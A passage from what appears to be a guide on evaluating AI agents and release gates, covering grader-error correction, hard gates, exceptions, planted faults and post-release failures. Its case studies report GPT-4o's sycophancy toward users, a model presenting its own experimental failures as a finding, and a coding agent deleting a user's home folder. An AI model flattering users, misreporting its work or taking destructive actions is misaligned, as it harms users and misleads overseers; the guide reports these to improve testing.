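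Prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the agent's outputs. The shop's 100 bad and 300 good outputs aren't a random sample, because the team deliberately looked for failures. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 6%, for which the better grader reports 7.3%. On the labelled set, people fail 25% of outputs and the grader fails 24%, so the method adds one percentage point and gives 8.3%, which would wrongly put the agent over the 8% limit. The correction formula gives 6%, because it uses the grader's error rates on bad and good outputs separately and so doesn't depend on their proportions in the labelled set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found the same advantage in simulations where the mix of good and bad outputs changed. The correction formula's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while its own method's reached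 14 points.

PPI++ can also do worse than human labels alone if the team has few labels and the grader's verdicts are only weakly related to people's. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trace this to the weight, which the method estimates from the same few labels. For normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the grader's verdicts and people's exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 200. They also find that the usual version tends to give intervals that are too narrow. To avoid this, the team can estimate the weight on one half of the labels, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the two results.

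Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models graded much weaker ones. A team that grades its agent with a similar model can therefore expect only modest savings.

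### The bounded-error method

In April 2026, several of the researchers behind the Feng test proposed a method for teams with very few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) finds the combination of true failure rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate that makes all the observed verdicts most likely. With plenty of data, the unrestricted method is about as precise as PPI++, but with few labels it can settle on implausible error rates for the grader. The full method therefore restricts the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to intervals based on the labelled outputs. For the weak grader, which caught 8 of 20 bad explanations, the catch rate would have to lie between about 29% and 53%.

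These are 75% intervals, so they will sometimes exclude the true rate and bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept a small bias to reduce random variation. Collecting more graded outputs doesn't remove the bias, and when failures are rare it comes mostly from errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. At a true failure rate of 8%, a one-point error in that rate shifts the estimate 11.5 times as much as a one-point error in the assumed catch rate.

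In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that estimates separate error rates for the grader's more and less confident grades reduced it by up to about 30%. Because these are squared errors, the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%, respectively. The gains were largest with the fewest labels.

The method suits early development, when the team has perhaps 50 labels and wants the best available estimate of how the agent is doing. It is less suitable for deciding whether a row passes, because the analysis concerns the size of the error and not the risk of certifying a bad agent. The method also uses the same labels for the estimate and the intervals, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this.

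### When the error rates change

The correction formula and Feng's test both assume that the grader makes mistakes on the current agent at the same rates as on the labelled outputs. Suppose a new version of the agent makes subtler mistakes, and the better grader's catch rate falls from 90% to 50% without anyone noticing. If the new version fails 10% of the time, the grader marks 2% + 48% × 10%, or 6.8%, of its outputs as failures. That is below the limit of 7.4%, so the agent passes, and the correction formula estimates its failure rate at 5.5% instead of 10%.

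A change in users can have the opposite effect. If customers start writing in a mix of languages and the grader's false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 5%, an agent that actually fails 5% of the time gets a reported failure rate of about 9.3%, and the shop would hold back a good agent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from real data in which correcting for grader error made a comparison between two models less accurate. Two graders marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology, both graders were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. For one grader, Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but that grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind.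 The correction formula, with one set of error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49, which appeared to confirm the wrong ranking.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference between the two values could be zero. This check can miss smaller differences. On mathematics questions, the same grader passed it and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the corrected comparison put Gemma 8.9 points behind. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, gave about the right answer on mathematics. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at about 15 points.

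Updating the grader can cause the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether a team could convert an old grader's scores into a new one's using 40 outputs that both had scored. The conversion helped modestly with one grader and made the results worse with another, so running the new grader on the labelled outputs is safer.

If the fresh labels for each new version of the agent include a random sample of 200 or more, the shop can use PPI++ on that sample, which needs no error rates from earlier versions. It can keep the correction formula for labeled sets with extra failures, provided those failures come from the current version. If the agent fails 6% of the time, a random sample of 200 contains about 12 failures. That is too few to measure the catch rate well, but enough to notice if the grader now misses most of them.

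## Turning row results into a release rule

Once testing is over, every row of the shop's matrix has a result, corrected for grader error where necessary. The operations director still needs a rule that turns eight results into one recommendation. Many release rules have three outcomes: promote the version, hold it while someone investigates, or roll back to the version before it. If customers have never used the new version, rolling back just means discarding it. The shop could apply these steps in order:

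1. If a hard gate fails, hold the release. Nobody may grant an exception.
2. If any row has no valid result, hold the release until it has one.
3. If any other row misses its threshold, hold the release. If the result falls in a middle band just below the threshold, the director may grant an exception.
4. If every row passes, recommend promotion.

Once customers are using the agent, a hard-gate failure in the live version means rolling it back.

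### Hard gates and averages

An average over rows can hide a serious failure, just as a weighted score for a single trial can. *RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) addresses this by separating eligibility from ranking. It presents free software that controls changes to systems that look up documents before answering. The software rules out any version that fails a hard gate and uses weighted scores only to rank the rest. In one test, a cheaper configuration reduced answer quality by more than the preset limit, so the software did not promote it.

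An average also depends on who chooses the weights. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) offers three sets of weights for judging whether a system is ready for release. Policy compliance makes up 25% of the score when risk is the priority and 15% when speed is. Maiorano also makes compliance a hard gate.

Missing results can raise an average because the harness leaves them out of the calculation, though it lists them next to the score. Suppose only three measures apply, with weights of 15%, 25% and 20%, and a version scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on them. Its weighted average is 0.77. If a software fault loses the third result, the average rises to 0.90. This is a realistic worry because the answer relevance measure in Maiorano's experiments came back empty in every run.

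*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that an IT consulting firm uses to assess clients' document-search assistants. The system can promote a version, send it to manual review, block it, or mark it "not evaluable", a separate outcome for missing evidence. It never promotes a version if a test case has no results or a grader returns a malformed reply.

A row should be a hard gate if its failure alone would make the director refuse the release. It also needs a grader the team trusts, because nobody can overrule the result. Zeloni and colleagues let a row graded by a language model block a release only after a check against human labels. Until then, a failure in that row leads to manual review. The check is justified because one cheap grader they tested never returned a malformed reply but scored a faithful answer above an unfaithful one only about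 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Both of the shop's hard gates use code graders.

### The middle band

A middle band sends borderline results to a person. Zeloni and colleagues simulated how well this works when a new version competes with an old one. Their rule estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points lower. It blocks the version if that probability is at least 80% and sends it to a person if it is between 40% and 80%. With 200 test cases, the results were:

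| True change in the pass rate | Promoted | Sent to a person | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| No change | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| Five points better | 99% | 1% | 0% |

More than a fifth of the worse versions still went out without anyone looking at them, and with 20 test cases, a third did. With 200 test cases, a simple rule that promoted any version scoring no more than three points below the old one let through 29% of the worse versions.

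The limits of the band strongly affect how many worse versions the rule promotes. When Zeloni and colleagues sent versions to a reviewer only when the probability was at least 50%, the rule promoted between 30% and 44% of the worse versions, depending on the number of cases, which was sometimes more than the simple rule promoted. The simulation also stops when a version reaches the reviewer, so it doesn't include the reviewer's decision. If half of all new versions were worse and half unchanged, about two in three of those reaching the reviewer would be worse, and the reviewer would still have to work out which.

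Reviewers therefore need more than the score that put the version in the band. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for improving agents, bases its release decision on which test cases a new version fixes and which it breaks. The shop's reviewer can start with the transcripts of the broken cases.

Suppose the shop sets a middle band of 86% to 90% for clear explanations, and the agent passes 133 of 150 conversations, or 88.7%. The head of customer support reads the 17 failures. She might ask for an exception if most are correct but long-winded, but she should not if several left customers expecting money they won't get.

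### Exceptions and their records

In the shop, the row's owner requests an exception and the operations director approves it, as with changes to a threshold. Correcting a grader's mistake is not an exception. If the transcript shows that the grader failed a good trial, the team should change the result and record why. It should also recheck some of the trials that passed, because rechecking only the failures can raise the score but never lower it.

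An exception needs a written record. This one is illustrative:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Agent 1.3, tested with the matrix of 4 January |
| Row and result | Clear explanations, 88.7% against a threshold of 90% |
| Reason | 15 of the 17 failures were correct but too long; two used a term that the customer didn't know |
| Requested by | Head of customer support |
| Approved by | Operations director, 8 January |
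| Condition | Staff read 30 live conversations a week |
| Expires | 8 February, or when the next version replaces this one |

The expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming the new threshold. If the same row needs an exception three releases in a row, the director should either change the threshold openly or have the fault fixed.

Krueger and colleagues keep an append-only record, which people can add to but not delete from, and include the versions that failed. Zeloni and colleagues store a copy of the test set and thresholds with each decision, so that people can check the decision after both have changed. They also keep a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaks of personal data, that block a release even if someone has mistakenly set the row to "observe". Without this list, a wrong setting could let a release through as an exception that nobody approved.

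### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano used a rule with three outcomes in a case study published in March 2026. It concerns the marketing-analytics assistant whose thresholds came up earlier, a system of eight specialised agents that Maiorano's own team was developing. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the team ran 38 evaluations with between 13 and 133 tests each. The rule had five rows:

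| Row | Threshold | Range over the 38 runs | The two rolled-back builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | At least 80% | 91.5% to 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Keeping the context of earlier research questions | At least 90% | Always 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds | 8.5 and 12.3 seconds |
| Safety | At least 95% | 96% to 100% | 97% and 97% |
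| Evidence coverage: answers that cite a source when they need one | At least 80% | 50% to 100% | 50% and 50% |

The gate promoted builds that met every threshold, held builds that missed a threshold, and rolled back builds that fell below 70% of a target. The rollback limit for evidence coverage was 56%. In total, the gate promoted 36 builds, held none and rolled back two.

Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some rows removed. The gate would have promoted both bad builds without the evidence coverage row, but removing the safety row would have changed no decisions. This is a good argument for giving citations their own row, since both builds had perfect task success. It is weaker evidence that the gate is complete, because the "severe failures" in this comparison are the two builds that the gate itself rolled back, which the full gate could hardly have missed.

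The two failures came in the first two runs, which had identical coverage, and may well have had the same cause. The other 36 runs contain no failure that could test the gate. They also don't show how well a middle band works, because no build fell within one.

Two rows never showed a difference between builds. The context row stayed at 100%, and the safety row moved between 96% and 100% only when the number of tests changed. For example, all nine runs with 59 tests scored 97%, and all eight with 106 tests scored 96%. The same few safety tests may have failed every time. If so, someone should have read those tests.

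The evidence row probably contained few tests, because its score took only four values in 38 runs: 50%, 86%, 90% and 100%. Six out of seven is 86% and nine out of ten is 90%, so the row may have had about seven to ten tests, although larger numbers could also produce these scores. With ten tests, one more citation would have raised a build from 50% to 60% and changed its outcome from roll back to hold.

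Setting every roll-back limit at 70% of the target is also hard to justify. For safety, the limit would be 66.5%, so an assistant that failed a third of its safety tests would be held for investigation rather than rolled back. The published pseudocode also wrongly treats a higher number as better in every row, including response time. Taken literally, it would have promoted none of the 38 builds, since all were faster than the limit. The working software must have handled this differently, but a team should write down whether high or low is good for each row.

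### A check on 60 responses

Maiorano asked two people and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge 60 responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had rejected 20 of the responses and accepted 40.

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 83% | 0.36 |
| First person and gate | 67% | 0.17 |
| Second person and gate | 63% | 0.00 |
| Model and gate | 63% | 0.13 |
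| Model and first person | 80% | 0.44 |
| Model and second person | 73% | 0.15 |

The gate rejected 20 responses, 16 for slowness and four for faults that a reader of the reply can't detect, such as sending the question to the wrong agent. The model accepted 13 of those 20. It rejected nine of the 40 responses that the gate had accepted, because they were cut off, invented product features, gave generic answers or were in the wrong language. Maiorano concludes that the gate and the model complement each other because they detect different failures.

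That is a convincing explanation for the slow replies, but the nine rejections are a bigger problem for the gate. If those rejections were correct, more than a fifth of the accepted responses in the sample had faulty content, even though the task-success row averaged 98%. If they were mistaken, some of the disagreement is grader error. A kappa near zero is consistent with either explanation, and two people whose agreement with each other is only 0.36 can't easily determine which is right.

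A later paper, Maiorano's *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), describes the sample differently, as 20 expected passes, 20 borderline cases and 20 expected failures. It also implies that the model accepted all 16 slow replies, while the March study reports nine. These discrepancies make the exact figures somewhat uncertain.

### Why a clean record can't show that nothing was missed

The March study reports that no promoted build triggered a rollback in later runs. But those runs used the same gate, so any fault the gate can't detect would be missing from their record too. Finding such faults takes evidence from outside the gate, such as a separate set of tests or complaints from outside users, and the assistant had no outside users.

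Maiorano's later paper, from August 2026, reports separate tests of the same system. In one, a language model asked the assistant natural follow-up questions. In four of 15 conversations, the assistant answered the opening question acceptably and then lost the context completely. These conversations took place in May, so they don't prove that the March builds had the fault, but they do show that a score of 100% on a context row doesn't rule out serious context failures.

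In another test, simulated users tried to reach a goal, such as comparing two options and applying the better one. Its 21 runs produced one recommendation to promote, 13 to hold and seven to roll back. The original gate ran 83 times between February and May, and it held 29 builds and rolled back none. The simulated users are an imperfect standard, since nobody has checked their grader against human labels. In 21 of the 224 failures examined in one analysis, the simulated user stepped out of character, which isn't the assistant's fault. The only recommendation to promote came from the last of nine runs on the same day, when the pass rate and the threshold were both 70%.

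By then, the release rule had also changed to raise the limit on response time from 15 to 25 seconds and to roll back a build only if its pass rate fell below 60%. Both builds that the March gate rolled back had perfect task success, so the new rule would have held them instead. A team that compares holds and rollbacks over time should note when the rule changed.

### Testing a gate with planted faults

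A team can also look for gaps in its gate by adding a known fault to a copy of the system, running the copy through the gate like any other version, and checking whether the right row fails.

Maiorano did this with the readiness harness on a system that sorts support tickets. One faulty version had instructions that biased where it sent tickets, and another lacked key safety rules. Each version handled 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets.

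| Tickets | Version | Met the policy | Sent to the right team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Original | 97% | 28% |
| Customer support | Biased | 88% | 35% |
| Customer support | No safety rules | 0% | 35% |
| IT | Original | 93% | 38% |
| IT | Biased | 92% | 37% |
| IT | No safety rules | 0% | 40% |

The gate rejected the faulty version in all four tests. In three of them, the faulty version sent more tickets to the right team than the original did, so a rule based on accuracy alone would have ranked it higher.

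A fall from 97% to 0% is easy to catch, however. On the IT tickets, the biased version met the policy only about two points less often than the original, or roughly one ticket. A gate that reacts to one ticket may also reject good versions, and Maiorano didn't test this by running an unchanged version through it. A revised set of instructions, which the paper presents mainly as a gain in speed, lowered policy compliance by about eight points on both kinds of ticket. A drop no larger than this helped to fail the biased version on customer-support tickets. With only four faults tested, catching all of them is still consistent with a gate that would catch just under half of such faults in general.

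The choice of faults affects what the test can show. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of faults planted in cloud-computing software, distinguishes between a change that prevents a service from starting and a small defect that lets it keep running with inconsistent data. A refund agent that crashes will fail nearly every row, so the crash reveals little about any particular row.

Some planted faults have no effect. In *From Logs to Faults* (2026), researchers planted faults in 634 runs of document-search systems. Graders who didn't know where the faults were, or whether there were any, confirmed one at the intended stage in only 345 runs. The team should therefore check that a fault changed what the agent did before counting it as missed.

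*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) judges newly written tests with planted faults, keeping only the faults that the existing tests miss and that some test could detect. The shop can use the same selection to decide which tasks to add. The selection doesn't work for measuring the gate's catch rate, because it removes every fault the gate catches and so the measured rate would be zero.

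The refund team might start with these versions:

| Planted fault | Row that should fail |
|---|---|
| The instructions no longer mention the identity check | Identity check |
| The agent receives last year's refund policy | Explanation faithful to policy |
| The refund tool accepts amounts up to $1,000 | Adversarial requests |
| The instructions say to avoid handing customers to staff | Handover to staff |
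| The software skips the identity check in 1% of refunds | Identity check, in about 95% of test runs |
| None | None |

The table should include the unchanged version because a gate that fails every version would catch every planted fault. An engineer should prepare the versions without telling the reviewers of borderline results which is which, so that the exercise also tests the middle band.

### The rule applied to the refund agent

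Suppose the shop's agent gets these results (all numbers are illustrative):

| Row | Result | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check before any refund | 297 of 299 (99.3%) | No failure | Fail, hard gate |
| Correct refund in the database | 984 of 1,000 (98.4%) | 97% | Pass |
| Explanation faithful to policy | 189 of 200 (94.5%) | 92% | Pass |
| Clear explanations | 143 of 150 (95.3%) | 90% | Pass |
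| Handover to staff | 58 of 60 handed over when needed, 4 of 60 when not (95.0% correct) | At least 95% and at most 10% | Pass |
| Adversarial requests | 200 of 200 (100%) | No refund | Pass |
| Regression set | 149 of 150 (99.3%) | 99% | Pass |
| Latency | 96.1% of replies within 8 seconds | 95% | Pass |

The average score is 97.2%. The failing row has one of the highest scores in the table, and fixing its fault would raise the average by less than a tenth of a point. But at that row's failure rate, the agent would skip the identity check in about 13 of every 2,000 refunds.

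The rule stops at its first step, so the shop holds the release. The hold stands even if the payments lead objects that both unchecked refunds went to the right customer. The team made this row a hard gate so that nobody would have to argue, a few days before the launch, about whether lucky outcomes should count.

The security lead reads the two transcripts. In both, the customer gave a name, an email address and an order number in the first message, and the agent treated these as proof of identity. An engineer changes the refund tool to reject any request without a successful identity check. This creates a new version, so the team runs all eight rows again. Other rows would show whether the change has caused new faults, since the agent might now tell customers that their refund is on its way when the tool has refused it. The team adds the two failed tasks to the regression set and uses 299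 new tasks for the identity row.

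## Why systems that pass can still fail in use

Suppose the repaired agent passes all eight rows and the shop starts using it. Two weeks later, the head of customer support notices that it sides with angry customers. When a parcel is late, the agent tells them that the courier probably stole it and that they should complain in public. Its refunds are correct and its policy explanations are accurate and clear, so it would still pass every row. The matrix has no row for this behaviour because nobody thought of it.

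### No row for the failure

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company considers this a safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

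The update had gone through the usual review, which had four main parts:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed about the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers worried about the change in tone and style, and some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
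| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide | Nothing about sycophancy, which they didn't track |
| A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured it.

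OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' impressions, and it chose to launch, which it says was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Engineers changed its instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

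Its early explanation is that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more sycophantic. One of them was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal probably rewarded agreement, and the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing one change at a time, as GitHub does, would not have been enough, because the combination needed its own test for sycophancy.

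The same explanation suggests why the A/B test was little help. It measured ratings and preferences, so a model that had learned to please the people rating it would do well. A more independent test would have checked something users don't reward, such as whether the model corrects a person who is confidently wrong.

OpenAI's decision to launch despite its testers' doubts is easier to criticize in hindsight, because experienced testers probably have doubts about many releases, and a company that held back every version somebody disliked would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days, collected the conversations that bothered the testers, and written 50 similar test prompts. If the old model had agreed with a false claim in five of them and the new one in 20, OpenAI would have had a result that was hard to ignore instead of a vague impression.

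OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. Previously, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress, not to block launches. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the deployment process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It now plans to announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

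Before release, the shop can look for missing rows by checking, for each of the agent's instructions, which test would fail if the agent broke it. It can also ask someone outside the team to spend an afternoon talking to the agent without a script. After release, somebody should read a random sample of conversations. Complaints alone won't reveal this kind of fault, because a customer may well give five stars to an agent that tells her she is right to be furious.

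### Tests that are easier than the work

A row can also cover the right behaviour but test an easier version of it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated tests.

Maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also approved 68% of 47 human-written changes, and METR divided each model's approval rate by that baseline. A 34% approval rate therefore became an adjusted score of 50%.

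After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about finishing touches, METR also counted as approved every change that they rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The result was very similar.

The reasons for rejection show how a benchmark score can rise without much benefit to the people who use the work. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers would accept hardly moved. The benchmark score still rose clearly, because many changes that would previously have failed the automated tests now passed them. Maintainers would still have rejected these changes, but only for poor code quality.

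Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in METR's study, so the gap may be smaller today. The evidence that benchmark scores were improving faster than approval rates is weak, and it mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period.

Epoch AI has run a comparable test of current models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. In the first round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, meaning that their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

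The second round, in November, covered six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. On Epoch's own work, however, Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. The index therefore gave little indication of this gap, or of how much correction the two models' work would need.

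An output that meets 65% of the requirements can still take a lot of work to repair. In one task from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader could reasonably give it credit for running the experiment and writing up the results, but a person would have to notice the mistake and redo most of the work. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised each of the outputs if an employee had submitted it.

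These results come from a few tasks at one organisation, and the choice of tasks makes AI look somewhat less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that job. In November, two Claude models also produced an analysis of a data centre that was as good as a contractor's would be.

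The refund team's tests are probably also easier than the real work, because its simulated customers give the right order number, stay on one subject and answer the agent's questions. Real customers send a blurry photo, ask about two parcels at once and come back the next day to argue. Before release, the team could replay 40 old conversations from the support queue and ask staff whether they would have sent the agent's replies without changes. After release, it could record how long staff spend repairing the agent's work, which the matrix leaves out. Repairing 300 conversations a month at ten minutes each would take 50 hours.

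### A different system in production

Even a realistic test may say little if customers get a different system from the one the team tested. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025. The company had not deliberately changed the models. The faults were in the software and servers that run them:

- From 5 August, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%.
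- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of server sometimes made Claude produce very unlikely text, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.
- In the same week, new code exposed an older fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Claude normally chooses each piece of text from a list of likely candidates, and this fault sometimes removed the most likely one.

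Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks had not revealed the faults, and neither had releasing changes to a small group first. Anthropic gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a fault could spoil part of an answer without changing the test result. The evaluations were also noisy, and the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

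The first fault would have been hard to see in an overall score. If it affected 0.8% of requests and ruined all of them, a pass rate of 97.2% would fall to 96.4%. With the 1,000 trials in the shop's refund row, a drop that small could be due to chance. Yet about 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too.

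Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, adding tests for unexpected characters and promising to run quality evaluations continuously on the live systems. Those measures are aimed at faults in the servers, and the next serious case came from changes to a product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* concerns three changes in March and April 2026:

| Change | What testing showed | What went wrong in use |
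|---|---|---|
| 4 March: Claude Code reasons less by default, so that users wait less | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks | Users found it less intelligent and preferred to wait |
| 26 March: the software discards old reasoning after a conversation has been idle for an hour | The change passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | A fault made the software discard reasoning at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
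| 16 April: new instructions limit most final answers to 100 words | No decline in the chosen evaluations over several weeks | The quality of the code fell |

In the first case in the table, the evaluations detected a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept it. The second fault appeared only after a user had left a conversation for more than an hour, so a test that runs without a break would miss it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard for engineers to reproduce. A broader set of evaluations would have helped with the third change. When Anthropic ran one during the investigation, removing one line of the instructions at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the change.

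Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. These steps are important because agent software changes so often. *Don't Blame the Model* (Vaughan, 2026) cites measurements of five open-source agent harnesses, four of which had between 10 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for VS Code, a widely used code editor. A team that tests a coding agent on Monday may be using different software by Wednesday, even though the model has the same name.

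Complaints that an agent has become worse don't always have a single cause. When OpenAI's Codex team investigated such complaints about its coding agent, it found no single large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) attributes the complaints to several smaller problems and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

The refund team already records the versions of its model, instructions and policy documents at the top of the matrix. A script can compare that record with the live system before launch and every night afterwards. The team should also run some tasks through the real chat window with a test account, and report the results for each server separately. If the shop had ten servers and one still held last year's refund policy, the average score would fall only a little, but every customer on that server could get a wrong answer.

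### Rare failures

A fault that occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999^300) of appearing at least once in 300 trials. A service with 10,000 conversations a day will have about ten such failures a day. A team can therefore miss a fault in testing that its customers encounter every day.

In July 2026, some users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whose team investigated a handful of reports and found that, in most cases, the user had given Codex full access to the computer and switched off the protections that would have confined it or reviewed its actions. The model then tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake. The failure rate is unknown because OpenAI doesn't say how many people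 used Codex in this way, but even a very low rate matters when a single failure can destroy someone's work.

A failure that is rare overall can be common under particular conditions, so a team can find it in fewer trials by creating those conditions deliberately. Suppose the refund agent pays twice in 5% of conversations where the refund tool times out, and the tool times out in 2% of conversations. The overall rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or one in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the team would need about 3,000 ordinary trials, but only 59 if it made the tool time out in each one.

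This works only if the team thinks of the right condition. The team can start by listing how each tool could fail, then combine those failures with unusual situations, such as a customer with two identical orders. Other companies' incident reports are useful too. An engineer who has read about the deleted files might ask what would happen if the refund agent confused a test account with a real one.

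Rare faults can also add up. Suppose an agent has 20 unrelated faults, each of which affects one conversation in 1,000. About 2% of conversations go wrong, so the agent would probably pass a row with a 97% threshold. In 300 trials, the team can expect to see about five of the faults. If the team fixes those five and reruns the same tasks, the agent may well pass all of them, although about 1.5% of real conversations would still go wrong. With new tasks, the team would probably find three or four more faults.

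After release, the shop may be slow to notice a rare fault. At 2,000 requests a month, a fault in one of every 1,000 conversations causes about two failures a month. If only one in five affected customers complains, the shop will get a complaint about every ten weeks, and each will look like a one-off. Code-based graders take little compute, so the shop can run the identity grader on every live refund and catch a missing check without waiting for a customer to report it.

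### Scores that lose their meaning

A row that was once a good test can become a poor one, most simply because its tasks go out of date. If the shop starts selling gift cards in the spring and nobody adds tasks about them, the score for correct refunds stays at 98% while the agent makes mistakes with gift cards every day. To catch this, the team can sort a sample of live conversations by subject once a month and compare the mix with that of its tasks.

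Answers to public benchmarks can also leak into a model's training data. This is one reason OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a measure of frontier progress. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) dates OpenAI's announcement of that decision to 23 February 2026.

One remedy for leakage is to use tasks that have never been public. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' private code. Eight combinations of model and harness made 640 attempts in total, and the best, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Older models had already passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The difference can't be attributed to leakage alone, because the private tasks may be harder and there are only ten of them.

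Epoch AI used a more direct check for a benchmark based on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago. Models know a great deal about the game from their training data, so the researchers also had them play the sequel, which came out in 2026, as Mantell and Stewart describe. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the hardest setting is easier in the sequel, but the result suggests that Astra's skill didn't come only from what it had read about the original game.

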